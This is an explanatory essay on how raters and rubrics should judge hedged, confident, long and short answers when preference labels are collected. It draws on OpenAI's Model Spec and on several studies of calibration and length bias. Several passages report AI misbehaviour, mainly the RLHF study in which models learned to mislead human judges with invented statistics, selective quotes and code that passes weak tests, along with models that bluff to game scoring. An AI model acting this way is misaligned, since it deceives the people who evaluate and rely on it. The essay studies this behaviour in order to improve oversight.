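A hedge helps the user only if the model hedges more often when it is wrong. If a model gets 75 of 100 questions right, and hedges 20 of its 25 wrong answers and 15 of its 75 right ones, a hedged answer has a 43 per cent chance of being right (15 of 35). An answer without a hedge has a 92 per cent chance (60 of 65). If the model hedged all 100 answers, each would have the same 75 per cent chance, and the user couldn't tell which to check.

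A blanket disclaimer such as "I'm an AI and can make mistakes" does little to help raters choose between answers. If two responses are otherwise equal, raters should prefer the one without it. They also shouldn't treat a confident wrong answer as hedged just because a disclaimer follows it. A product can give this warning once, outside the responses. OpenAI (2025) notes in its Model Spec that ChatGPT already asks users to check important facts.

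The same version of the Spec nevertheless requires a brief disclaimer on medical, legal and financial questions, stating that the assistant is not a professional or recommending one where appropriate. This requirement depends on the topic and applies even when the model is sure of its answer. In one example, a user feels dizzy on standing up. The approved reply says this is typically a sudden drop in blood pressure, lists common causes, and tells the user when to see a doctor. The Spec rejects the bare diagnosis "You have orthostatic hypotension." In another example, a user asks about buying a company's shares, and the Spec rejects a reply that says the assistant isn't a licensed adviser and offers only generalities. A rater applying this policy should check that the reply includes the disclaimer and also answers the question.

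A hedge on a plain fact is a fault, though a smaller one than a confident error. "I believe water may boil at around 100 °C at sea level" makes the user check a fact that the model could have stated plainly. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of such hedges in a game of 50 rounds. Participants gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and learned the result each time. In one version, the model expressed doubt about five correct answers during the first 20 rounds. Participants averaged 66 per cent in the affected rounds but 98 per cent later, once the model's wording matched its accuracy. In another version, the model sounded certain about five wrong answers, and participants averaged 76 per cent at first and only 86 per cent later. Unneeded hedges therefore lowered scores more at first, but false confidence affected them for longer. Each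 version had only 25 participants, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth to exclude careless ones.

A hedge is most useful when it identifies the uncertain claim. "Ferdinand de Lesseps led the project, and I think the canal opened in 1869, but check the year" shows the user which claim to look up, whereas "I'm not completely sure about any of this" casts equal doubt on both. If two hedged responses make the same claims, raters should prefer the one that hedges only the uncertain ones.

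Vague words also weaken a hedge. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people took "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89 per cent, with an average of 42. Listeners also thought "possible" meant a higher chance for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. Percentages are clearer but can suggest more precision than the model has. A rubric can avoid both problems by favouring hedges that tell the user what to do about the doubt, such as checking a date before printing it.

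A model should say "I don't know" only when it can't usefully narrow the answer down. The hedged reply in the original Suez pair gave "some time in the 1860s", which is true and enough for a reader who only needs the decade. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about birthdays, where "Sometime in autumn" can be a better answer than an invented date. A less specific claim can replace a hedge, and raters should judge whether the remaining detail is true and useful.

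### What a single pair can't show

To apply the order, a rater needs to know which claims are true, and often can't find out. If one reply gives a year for the canal's opening and the other apologises, a rater who doesn't know the date and has no time to check will choose based on whether they prefer assertive or modest writing. The label then records that preference as if it were a judgement about the answer.

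Even a rater who knows the correct answer can't tell from one pair whether a hedge was appropriate, because calibration can only be measured over many answers. The rater may penalize an appropriate "probably" because the answer was wrong, or mistake a confident lucky guess for knowledge.

A developer could accept this and hope the errors cancel out over thousands of labels. Whether they do depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a hedge. Kalai and colleagues address this in their proposed scoring rule for tests of language models.

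### A scoring rule that makes guessing unprofitable

Most tests give a model 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student who bluffs in an exam, and argue that this scoring is one reason models still state plausible falsehoods after training.

Their alternative sets a confidence threshold t and tells the model about it in the question. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

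p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is zero when p equals t and positive when p is higher, so answering beats abstaining only above the threshold. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A guess with a 60 per cent chance of being right is then worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model does better to abstain. (Kalai and colleagues print the penalty for this threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

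| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score of a 60% guess | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong marking) | 0 | 0.6 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Guess |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

The penalty matches the earlier example about users if looking something up is worth nothing to them. A correct answer is then worth 1 and a wrong one −3, so the model should stop hedging once its confidence reaches 75 per cent.

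Kalai and colleagues insist on stating the threshold because how cautious a model should be depends on it. They accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, but consider this impractical because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. An arbitrary threshold is still fair if the model is told what it is. A tester can also ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the error rate falls as the threshold rises.

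"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that nine of ten widely used tests gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a model uses a rubric to grade responses from 1 to 10, but the rubric's wording suggests that admitting ignorance may score below a "fair" response that contains false claims. People who write rubrics for human raters can make the same mistake by describing a middling answer as "attempts the question but contains some errors" and a poor one as "does not answer".

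### From points to preference labels

A rater reports which response is better but not by how much, so converting the rule into preferences loses the penalty of 3. Suppose a developer collects 100 pairs of responses to questions that the model gets right 60 per cent of the time. Both responses in each pair make the same claim, one plainly and one with a hedge. If the raters know the truth and follow the four-way order perfectly, the plain response wins the 60 pairs where the claim is correct, and the hedged one wins the other 40.

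If the reward model can't distinguish true claims from false ones, it learns only that unhedged wording wins 60 per cent of comparisons. This gives confidence a score advantage of 0.405, which training can amplify, as in the earlier example about length. Even perfect labels would therefore train the policy to state guesses as facts when they have a 60 per cent chance of being right. The break-even point between hedging and confidence is a 50 per cent chance of being right, whatever threshold the developer intended.

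Weighting the pairs differently in training can restore the penalty. If each pair with a wrong claim counts t/(1 − t) times, which is three times for a threshold of 75 per cent, the hedged responses get two thirds of the total weight, 120 against 60. At 75 per cent accuracy, each side gets 75. A real training run may differ from this arithmetic, because the reward model will recognise some of the false claims and pick up other differences between the responses. Asking raters how strongly they prefer a response could also capture the penalty, but most developers discard the answer before training.

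Other parts of the scoring rule don't carry over. Users rarely say how sure they want the model to be, so the rubric has to specify the stakes raters should assume, for example that the user will act on the answer without checking it. The rule also classifies each response as correct, incorrect or an abstention, which Kalai and colleagues themselves call a false trichotomy. A biography with 30 true statements and one false date fits none of these categories. Raters need to judge its claims separately and give more weight to errors that the user might act on.

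The rule works only if the marker has the correct answer. Otherwise, the marker can't tell which pairs contain a wrong claim, so the weights have no effect.

### How raters have treated unsure answers

The studies of this question date from 2023 and 2024, so their models are outdated, but the human habits they found may well persist.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to respond cautiously, as if they didn't know the topic, or authoritatively, as if they knew it well. One group of crowdworkers marked the errors in each response, a second rated its overall quality, and a third rated how assertive it was. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate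 the true error rates.

Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive responses. They thought cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers acknowledge that their own marks were not an unbiased standard. They also excluded responses that refused the task, which made up 24 per cent of cautious responses and 3.5 per cent of ordinary ones.

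Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality. This is weaker evidence of bias, because good responses may simply sound more assertive. Relying on one overall score is more worrying, because refusing a reasonable request lowered that score the most of the ten types of error in the study, and factual errors lowered it much less. A rater who counts "I don't know" as a refusal may therefore penalize it more than a falsehood.

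Asking raters to score accuracy separately doesn't fully solve the problem. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a response that a model had written for a different prompt. The instructions told raters to judge factual accuracy on its own, so the mismatch should have lowered the relevance score but not the accuracy score. Raters lowered both. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first and then let it affect the individual scores. They think precise instructions, several examples and a trained group of raters would reduce the effect.

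Zhou and colleagues found a bias against expressions of doubt across four public collections of preference pairs, one of them synthetic. Such expressions appeared in 5.02 per cent of the rejected texts and 4.47 per cent of the chosen ones. When they compared texts in pairs, hedged texts won 9 per cent less often than plain ones. Expressions of certainty gave no advantage and were slightly more common in rejected texts.

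The comparison doesn't control for whether the texts were correct. In the same paper, nine models answered multiple-choice questions, and their hedged answers were correct 32 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for answers that expressed certainty. If the hedged texts in the preference data were also wrong more often, raters had a good reason to reject some of them. A better test would compare the same claim with and without a hedge.

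### Reward models and graders that penalise doubt

A reward model can heavily penalize expressions of doubt even when the labels show only a slight bias against them. Zhou and colleagues had a public reward model score replies to questions about capital cities, using only the opening of each reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82, and expressions of doubt −1.86. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the gap of 5.89 between plain and doubtful openings would mean that raters choose the plain one more than 99 times in 100. The penalty may differ for complete responses, since none of these replies contained an answer.

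In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test of reward models, and changed only the stated confidence. They added a line to each response with a random score, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of the same response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even if the response was the worse of its original pair. The models also picked the worse response in a pair much more often when it had a high score and the better response had a low one.

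Ordinary preference data rarely include confidence scores, so raters can't have taught this bias directly. The models may have generalized from other text, where a high score usually accompanies something good. A developer who adds confidence scores to a product therefore needs preference labels for responses that include them.

Leng and colleagues created such labels without new human work. They fine-tuned the reward model to prefer high confidence on the response that raters had chosen and low confidence on the one they had rejected. These preferences match the first and last comparisons in the four-way order, which rank confident above hedged when the answer is good and hedged above confident when it is bad. Compared with ordinary training, the method reduced calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on school maths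 problems, the error fell by 6.44 percentage points and accuracy rose by 2.73.

Their second method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the confidence statement, scores the rest of the response, and compares the result with a running average of recent scores:

final reward = score + 2 × (score − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

On a confidence scale from 0 to 1, a response that scores 1 point above average and states a confidence of 0.9 gains 2 × 1 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8 points. One that scores 1 point below average with the same confidence loses 0.8 points. This adjustment also reduced calibration error.

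Both methods use preference as a proxy for truth. If raters preferred a fluent falsehood, the first method trains the reward model to favour high confidence in it. The second method also favours high confidence in a falsehood if the reward model scores that answer too highly. Both adjustments are also symmetrical, with no equivalent of the threefold penalty for a confident error. They work well for correcting a bias towards high confidence scores, but the developer still needs accurate labels.

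Model graders had a similar problem even when they were given the right answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports tests of five graders on 2,000 answers to factual questions. The researchers used GPT-4o to add phrases of doubt or certainty without changing the facts, and people checked the results. Each grader saw the question, a reference answer and the response, then judged whether the response was correct. The table shows how often the graders accepted correct answers that GPT-4 had written.

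| Grader | No added phrase | Certainty added | Doubt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

GPT-4o rejected about a fifth more of the correct answers when they contained a hedge, while GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more. More capable graders were generally less sensitive to wording, but a developer couldn't have predicted GPT-4o's result from its capability. GPT-4o was much more reliable when it had to choose the correct response from two responses to an instruction. Its accuracy fell only from 93.3 to 88.3 per cent when the correct response had a hedge and the wrong one didn't.

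Another test shows how a grader's bias against hedging could distort training data. With Llama 3 70B as the grader, GPT-4o's responses beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6 per cent of comparisons, but in only 22.8 per cent after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses. Some loss is reasonable, since an unnecessary hedge makes a correct answer worse, but a reversal of that size would train a policy not to express uncertainty. These graders are all from 2024 or earlier, so a developer should run the same test on a current one to find out whether the bias persists.

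Human judges did much better on the factual questions. Nine people, in three groups of three, each judged 100 answers with the reference answer available. Their accuracy was 87.3 per cent on both plain answers and those with added certainty, and 87.0 per cent on those with added doubt. This suggests that people can look past the wording if they have the answer and a precise question. It doesn't show that they are indifferent to hedges, because the judges were deciding whether an answer was correct, not which of two they preferred.

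### Helping raters to check

Without a reference answer, raters may need far more time to judge an answer than a labelling task allows. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests.

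| | Reading, reward model from general preferences | Reading, reward model specific to the task | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval by human judges | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate, before → after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that judges accepted, before → after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, but they became more convincing, for example by inventing statistics, quoting selectively from the passage and arguing more consistently for a wrong choice. Judges who had the passage in front of them did worse than chance at assessing answers from the model trained with the task-specific reward model.

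Wen and colleagues used small models and two kinds of task, and they didn't measure hedging. Their results still matter for hedged answers, because the four-way order works only if raters can identify a confident wrong answer. Raters who don't have time to look for a source will rarely prefer an honest "I'm not sure" to an invented statistic.

More time would presumably help, since reading the passage alone takes about 15 minutes at 250 words a minute, five times what the judges had. But the task-specific reward model had learned from people with no time limit, and training against it still produced misleading arguments. Tools have limits too, as the students relied on a few simple tests of their own and the trained model wrote faulty programs that passed them. When the researchers instead trained models on whether answers were correct, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less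 often.

Reference answers are therefore the best remedy where they exist. The developer can prepare them before labelling starts, with a source and a date for each, since some answers change over time, such as the name of the mayor of Lyon. For questions without a prepared answer, raters need access to a search engine or the relevant document, and they shouldn't lose pay for taking the time to use it. The rubric should also tell them to settle which claims are true before they compare the wording, because a first impression can affect how they judge the facts.

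Expert raters can check claims that a search won't settle, such as whether two drugs interact. They cost more, so it makes sense to send them only the pairs that other raters couldn't resolve. Their expertise has to match the question, since training in chemistry doesn't help a rater judge an answer about tax law.

A "cannot verify" label lets raters flag a pair they can't check instead of guessing which response is better. The rubric shouldn't require them to prefer the hedged response whenever they are unsure, because that would teach the model to hedge on anything raters find difficult. InstructGPT's over-hedging may have come from a similarly broad instruction. The developer also shouldn't simply discard the flagged pairs, because models should often express doubt about claims that are hard to verify. Without these pairs, the dataset would consist mainly of easy questions, where the confident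 answer is usually right. An expert or a later check can settle some of the pairs, and the developer should count the rest by subject to see what is missing from the data.

Developers can also give raters evidence that no single response contains, such as the model's answers when asked the same question several times. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A rater who saw only one of those dates might have thought the model knew the answer, but the three together show that it was guessing.

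A developer can estimate how confident an answer should be by sampling, say, ten responses to each factual prompt and telling the rater how many agree. If six of the ten say the Suez Canal opened in 1869, a plain "1869" is correct but sounds more certain than the samples justify. The rubric could then say that a confident correct answer beats a hedged correct one only if at least eight of the ten samples agree, while a hedged wrong answer always beats a confident wrong one. On questions that the model gets right 60 per cent of the time, the hedged response would usually win, and the labels would no longer reward lucky guesses. The drawback is that raters must sometimes reject the response that would have been more useful to the person asking.

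A model's samples can agree and still be wrong, because a model can repeat the same mistake. When asked how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", one model answered two or three in each of ten trials, but the correct answer is one. Raters who saw only that most of the samples agreed might have accepted a confident "two", although any of them could have checked it by counting the letters.

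## When a longer answer should beat a shorter one

A rater has more to check in a longer answer. Suppose each claim in an answer has a 2 per cent chance of being false, independently of the others. An answer with five claims then has about a 10 per cent chance of containing an error, and one with thirty claims has about a 45 per cent chance. The longer answer probably tells the user more, but a rater who approves it is also more likely to be approving a mistake.

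In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user asks for a list of all the Monday-to-Sunday weeks between 27 November 2023 and 4 May 2024. The rejected reply offers only to count the weeks, while the approved one writes out the list, which would take 23 lines in full. The longer reply should win because the user asked for a list. But its last line gives the week as "Mon 4/28 - Sun 5/5", and 28 April 2024 was a Sunday. This error was missed before publication, and a rater checking 23 similar lines could easily miss it too.

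### Text that reassures without informing

Extra text can make readers more confident in an answer without making them better at judging whether it is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people in the United States saw a model's answers to hard exam and trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. One experiment, with 179 participants, varied the length of the explanation. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", about nine words in all.

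Participants trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and those with no explanation least. But the explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen right answer and wrong answer, participants rated the right one as more likely to be correct 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and 57 per cent with none, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The difference between 54 and 57 per cent is small enough to be chance. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 per cent of the time.

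These models are now old, and most participants knew little about the exam subjects. The researchers also varied the confident or doubtful wording regardless of whether the answer was right, which would have confused readers at any length. When they kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better at judging the answers than other participants who had read the models' ordinary explanations. A few accurate words about certainty therefore helped readers in a way that extra explanation did not.

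The long explanations gave reasons, so they weren't padding in the usual sense. A physicist might have used a paragraph about momentum to spot a mistake, but someone who couldn't follow the physics learned only that the explanation was long. Raters working outside their own subject have the same problem. A rubric can require them to give no credit for an explanation they can't follow and to send the pair to someone who can.

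### Added information and added words

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, try to separate length from what it brings. They treat the quality of a response as depending on a sum:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers features that don't depend on length, such as being correct, consistent and inoffensive. Information mass is the amount of information in the response. The researchers estimate it by conditional entropy, which is roughly the amount of content that couldn't be predicted from the prompt. Pasting the same response three times triples the word count but adds no information.

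In a test using GPT-4's responses to 805 prompts, with GPT-4 also as the grader, responses pasted three times lost to the originals more often than they won. So did responses that GPT-4 had filled with broad, unrelated detail. Responses that covered the subject thoroughly beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat brief ones. Extra length alone therefore didn't make a response more likely to win, at least when the padding was this crude.

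The researchers also told GPT-4 to keep each answer within a set word range. The grader compared these answers with GPT-4's ordinary ones, which averaged 364 words.

| Words requested | Average length | Information (entropy) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

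Between the first row and the last, the word count grew sixfold but the entropy rose by only a quarter. The win rate fell in the last row even though the entropy was still rising. Hu and colleagues attribute this fall to the responses becoming less desirable, for example less consistent.

A rubric writer shouldn't take 700 words as a target. The figure comes from one grader and a mix of prompts, and entropy doesn't distinguish a fact the user needs from an irrelevant or false one. Whether a passage is useful depends on who is reading it.

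Suppose a passage costs the user c to read, there is a probability p that they need it, and going without it would cost them v. The passage is worth including if

p × v > c

The 400-word sourdough answer gives five more possible causes than the 40-word one, at 72 extra words per cause, or about 17 seconds of reading at 250 words a minute. If a user who needs a missing cause can get it in a minute by asking again, the answer should include a cause only if it is at least 28 per cent likely (17/60). The five extra causes can't all be that likely if only one is correct, so most of them should be cut. But if the user would discover the omission only after spending three hours on another dense loaf, the threshold falls below 0.2 per cent, and the answer should probably include all six causes.

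Raters can't do this calculation for every paragraph, and the losses in it are invented. But it shows how two sensible people can disagree about whether the same text is padding. One assumes that a user who needs the text can ask a follow-up question, and the other assumes that the user would waste an afternoon without it. The rubric should state which to assume. The calculation also leaves out the risk that a reader of a longer answer will skip the important sentence among the unimportant ones.

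### Six rules and how they fail

| Rule | What speaks for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| No rule on length | Raters can respond to each prompt as they see fit | Shared habits decide, and training can amplify them |
| Prefer the shorter answer if the content is equal | Easy to explain, and the user loses nothing | One trivial extra fact exempts a padded answer |
| Every part must serve the request | Targets padding itself | Can favour a tidy answer that omits what the user needs |
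| Expected length for each kind of task | Quick to check | The model fills the range, whatever the question needs |
| Separate score for verbosity | Shows where raters differ | Does nothing without a weight, and the wrong weight always favours brevity |
| Compare only answers of similar length | Length can't sway the rater | No label shows that an answer was too long or too short |

Rubrics should say how to treat length, mainly because Singhal and colleagues found that even a slight preference for longer responses in the labels can make a policy's responses much longer. NVIDIA's rule, which favours the shorter response in a tie, is the mildest option and hard to object to. But it seldom applies, because two answers rarely have exactly the same content. An answer with one extra fact and 300 words of padding no longer ties with its rival, so the rule gives raters no reason to mark it down.

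Requiring every part of an answer to serve the request closes that gap. For each passage, the rater checks whether the user would lose anything if it were cut. This takes careful reading, and it can go wrong when a rater only counts faults. For example, "It depends on the recipe" contains no padding but is useless to someone whose loaf came out dense. So the rater has to check that each answer gives the user enough to act on before looking for text to cut.

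A rubric is easier to apply if it gives expected lengths, such as 50 words for a simple fact and 400 for a set of instructions. But a model can learn to reach a target length without adding anything useful. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for 800 to 1,000 words, its answers averaged 913 words, compared with 364 for the same prompts without a length instruction. An expected range is safer as a reason to read an answer more closely than as a scoring rule. If an answer is three times the expected length, the rater should find out why before marking it down.

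NVIDIA's raters scored verbosity separately in HelpSteer2. Such a score affects a preference only if the developer gives it a weight. If a high score means "long" and the weight is negative, the shorter answer always gains an advantage, even when it is too short. A scale from 1 (far too short) to 5 (far too long), with 3 as the best mark, avoids this because the developer can penalise the distance from 3.

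### Showing raters answers of similar length

As early as 2020, Stiennon and colleagues tried to keep length out of the comparison when training models to summarise. They used only posts whose human-written summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens, to limit the effect of length on quality.

The study by Hu and colleagues suggests that controlling for length can change human verdicts a good deal. Twenty-five researchers and technology professionals compared GPT-4's answers in different styles with a reference answer. Brief answers won 10.8 per cent of the time against GPT-4's ordinary answers, but 29.6 per cent against references in the same length range. The same change lowered the win rate for detailed answers from 61.6 to 56.0 per cent.

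The ranges were 200 words wide, so a 30-word answer could still be compared with one of 150 words, and some of the remaining gap may be due to length. The reference answers also had to meet a word limit, which may have made them worse. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that cutting or stretching an answer to a set length can change its meaning.

Comparing answers of similar length can also show how much of an apparent improvement is real. Hu and colleagues tested open models before and after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The largest model's answers grew from 184 words to 267, and its win rate rose by 8.3 percentage points. Against references of similar length, the win rate still rose by 7.0 points.

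As a rule for collecting training labels, though, matching has a serious drawback. Suppose a reward model's score is q + a × length, where q stands for everything except length. The difference between two responses is then

r_A − r_B = (q_A − q_B) + a × (length_A − length_B)

If the lengths are equal, the last term is zero for any value of a, so the labels contain no information about a. The raters can't teach the reward model to favour long answers, but they also can't correct it if it already does. A real reward model is more complicated than this formula, but its training data would also contain no case in which raters preferred a 60-word answer to a 400-word one. A developer could use matched pairs to learn about accuracy and clarity, but would still need unmatched pairs, and a rule for judging them, to teach the model when to stop.

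### The length clauses in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI has had a rule on length since *Introducing the Model Spec*, which listed "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits" among the default behaviours. Under the October 2025 version of this rule, a model should be detailed and informative, do laborious tasks without complaint, and produce something the user can use immediately, such as a complete email. It should also avoid uninformative or redundant text, which wastes the user's time and the money of developers who pay by the token.

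In a separate clause, OpenAI comes close to setting expected lengths by task, though it gives no numbers. It wants longer answers for complicated topics, step-by-step advice and matters that need nuance or sensitivity, and shorter ones when the user is chatting, trying out ideas or asking a simple factual question.

OpenAI's examples are more useful to raters than the clauses because they show when a reply is too short. In one, a user asks how many piano tuners there are in Chicago. OpenAI rejects the reply "There are probably about 100 piano tuners in Chicago" because it lacks an explanation. The approved reply gives the same number and then the assumptions behind it. A reply that works through the estimate before giving the number has only a minor fault. The explanation lets readers check assumptions, such as the city's population, rather than only reassuring them.

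When a user wants every variable renamed in a program too long for one message, OpenAI prefers a reply that delivers the first part in full and offers to continue. It rejects a refusal, a reply that breaks off in the middle, and an abridged version that the user would have to complete.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list later updates to the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026 but mention no change to the rules on length. The August update removed guidance for older models that couldn't reason before replying. That guidance probably included a passage allowing those models to put their working first on hard problems. If so, there is now less excuse for delaying the conclusion.

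### Warnings, restated questions, summaries and lists

Raters repeatedly see the same few kinds of doubtful text, so a rubric should address each one by name. The tests in this table are a proposal based partly on the Model Spec.

| Part | Keep it if | Treat it as padding if |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | It names a risk in what this user is about to do, and how to avoid it | It would fit any answer on the subject |
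| Restated question | The question had two meanings, and the model states which one it is answering | It repeats the user's words before answering |
| Closing summary | The answer is long, and its conclusion could not come first | It repeats what the user read a few lines earlier |
| List | The items are steps to follow or options to choose from | It breaks up an argument, or leaves the user to work out which items matter |
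| Offer of more help | It names a next step that the user probably needs | It would fit at the end of any reply |

OpenAI gives "writing efficient CUDA code is complex and requires a lot of reading and study" as an example of a disclaimer to avoid (CUDA is a system for programming graphics chips). This sentence doesn't help someone who has asked for such code, but a warning that a particular function will overwrite their files would. If a policy requires a disclaimer, as OpenAI's Model Spec does for medical questions, raters should ignore it when comparing answers unless it is longer than necessary.

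The Spec also tells models not to repeat substantial parts of the request or anything they have already told the user. In its example, a user who has just received installation instructions asks for a piece of code, and OpenAI rejects a reply that starts by repeating those instructions. A rater who sees only the last message would miss the repetition, so the form has to show the earlier conversation.

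Lists need more care because people tend to like them, as the human judges did in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues. OpenAI wants formatting to help the user scan a response. A numbered list does this for a recipe, where the cook keeps having to find the next step. When a question has one answer, a list can look organized and make it harder to notice that the response never settles on an answer.

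### A gold or silver necklace

In the necklace pair that Zhang and colleagues took from MultiPref, the prompt is "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" The 356-word response lists numbered factors to consider, from style to a sixth item that begins with "Personal". The 53-word response opens by saying that the choice depends on personal preference.

Zhang and colleagues print only fragments of both responses, so the verdicts below assume that neither goes on to recommend a metal and that only some of the six factors, such as what jewellery the person already wears, would help a buyer choose.

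| Rule | Winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No rule on length | Either | Each rater follows their own taste |
| Shorter answer if the content is equal | Long | The useful factors are extra content, so there is no tie |
| Every part must serve the request | Short | It has less text that a buyer could do without |
| The same rule, after asking which answer the user can act on | Long | Its useful factors give the buyer something to check |
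| Expected length of up to 100 words for a casual question | Short | The long answer is far over the limit |
| Expected length of 150 to 400 words for buying advice | Long | The short answer is far below the range |
| Separate score for verbosity | Either | The result depends on the weight |
| Similar lengths only | Neither | One answer is almost seven times as long, so raters never see the pair |

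Even the tie-break is less certain than it looks, because a rater who thinks the six factors merely spell out "it depends" could call the content equal and choose the short answer.

Suppose raters score length separately from helpfulness. They give the long answer 4 out of 5 for helpfulness and the short one 3. On the length scale, where 3 is the right length, they give the long answer 5 and the short one 3. If each point away from 3 subtracts w from the helpfulness score, the long answer ends up with 4 − 2w and the short one with 3. The long answer wins if w is below 0.5, so the person who sets w decides which answer wins, perhaps without seeing the pair.

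A better answer to the question could be shorter than both real responses, like this invented one of 38 words: "Match what they already wear: if most of their jewellery is silver, buy silver. If you can't find out, silver is the safer choice because a wrong guess costs less. Ask the shop whether you can exchange it." It gives the buyer a test, a fallback and a way to undo a mistake, so it should beat both. But if raters had to use a length range as a verdict, with a minimum of 150 words for buying advice, they would have to mark it down.

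On these assumptions, the longer of the two real responses should win narrowly. A buyer can skim six numbered items and use the one that helps, whereas being told that it depends on personal preference doesn't help them. If all six items turned out to be variations on personal taste, the short answer should win, so the rater has to read the items rather than compare word counts.

### A case for the longer answer

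In an invented example, a user asks how to start a car with a flat battery from a neighbour's car. The short answer reads: "Connect the two batteries with jump leads, red to red and black to black. Start your neighbour's car, wait a few minutes, then start yours." The long answer, at 180 words, gives the order for attaching the clamps. It explains that the last black clamp should go on bare metal in the engine bay, away from the flat battery, because a spark near the battery could ignite gas from it. It also explains how to remove the leads and warns the user not to try this if the battery is cracked or leaking.

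The long answer should win easily. The short one is simple to remember, but anyone who follows it will make the last connection at a battery, where a spark is most dangerous. The tie-break doesn't apply because the answers differ in content. Every part of the long answer serves the request, including the warning, which is about a risk in what this user is about to do. By the earlier sum, the warning is clearly worth a few seconds of reading because an explosion, though very unlikely, would do great harm.

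Suppose the model also wrote a version with the same steps, but added an opening paragraph on how common flat batteries are and a summary at the end. This version should still beat the 25-word answer but lose to the 180-word one. If the training data contain both comparisons, the reward model can learn that raters preferred the longer answer to the 25-word one for its steps. If the data contain only the comparison with the 25-word answer, length would explain the label equally well. A developer who wants the reward model to learn the difference between information and padding from raters' choices should therefore collect three versions of some answers: one that omits something important, one that is complete, and one that is complete but padded.

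### Is a liking for length a real preference?

Raters may choose longer answers because they want them. In the study by Hu and colleagues, brief answers won only 10.8 per cent of the time with human raters, compared with 16.0 per cent with the GPT-4 grader. People still slightly preferred detailed answers when the other answer was of similar length. A developer whose rubric penalises length could be imposing its own taste on everyone else, and Coyne takes this charge of paternalism seriously.

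Extra detail is often useful. A beginner may not know which follow-up question to ask, and a longer answer can help users whose needs the model can't predict. If raters prefer the longer answer because it contains something they would use, a rubric that favors the shorter one makes the model worse.

But raters, unlike users, are paid to read the answers and don't have to act on them. They also see the two responses side by side, so they can see what the shorter one left out, including things a user would never have missed. The 303 extra words about necklaces take about 73 seconds to read. A rater spends that time once, during paid work, while someone who asks ten such questions a day would lose 12 minutes daily. Hu and colleagues' raters were also professionals with expertise in language models, judging answers to other people's prompts, so their taste may not be typical.

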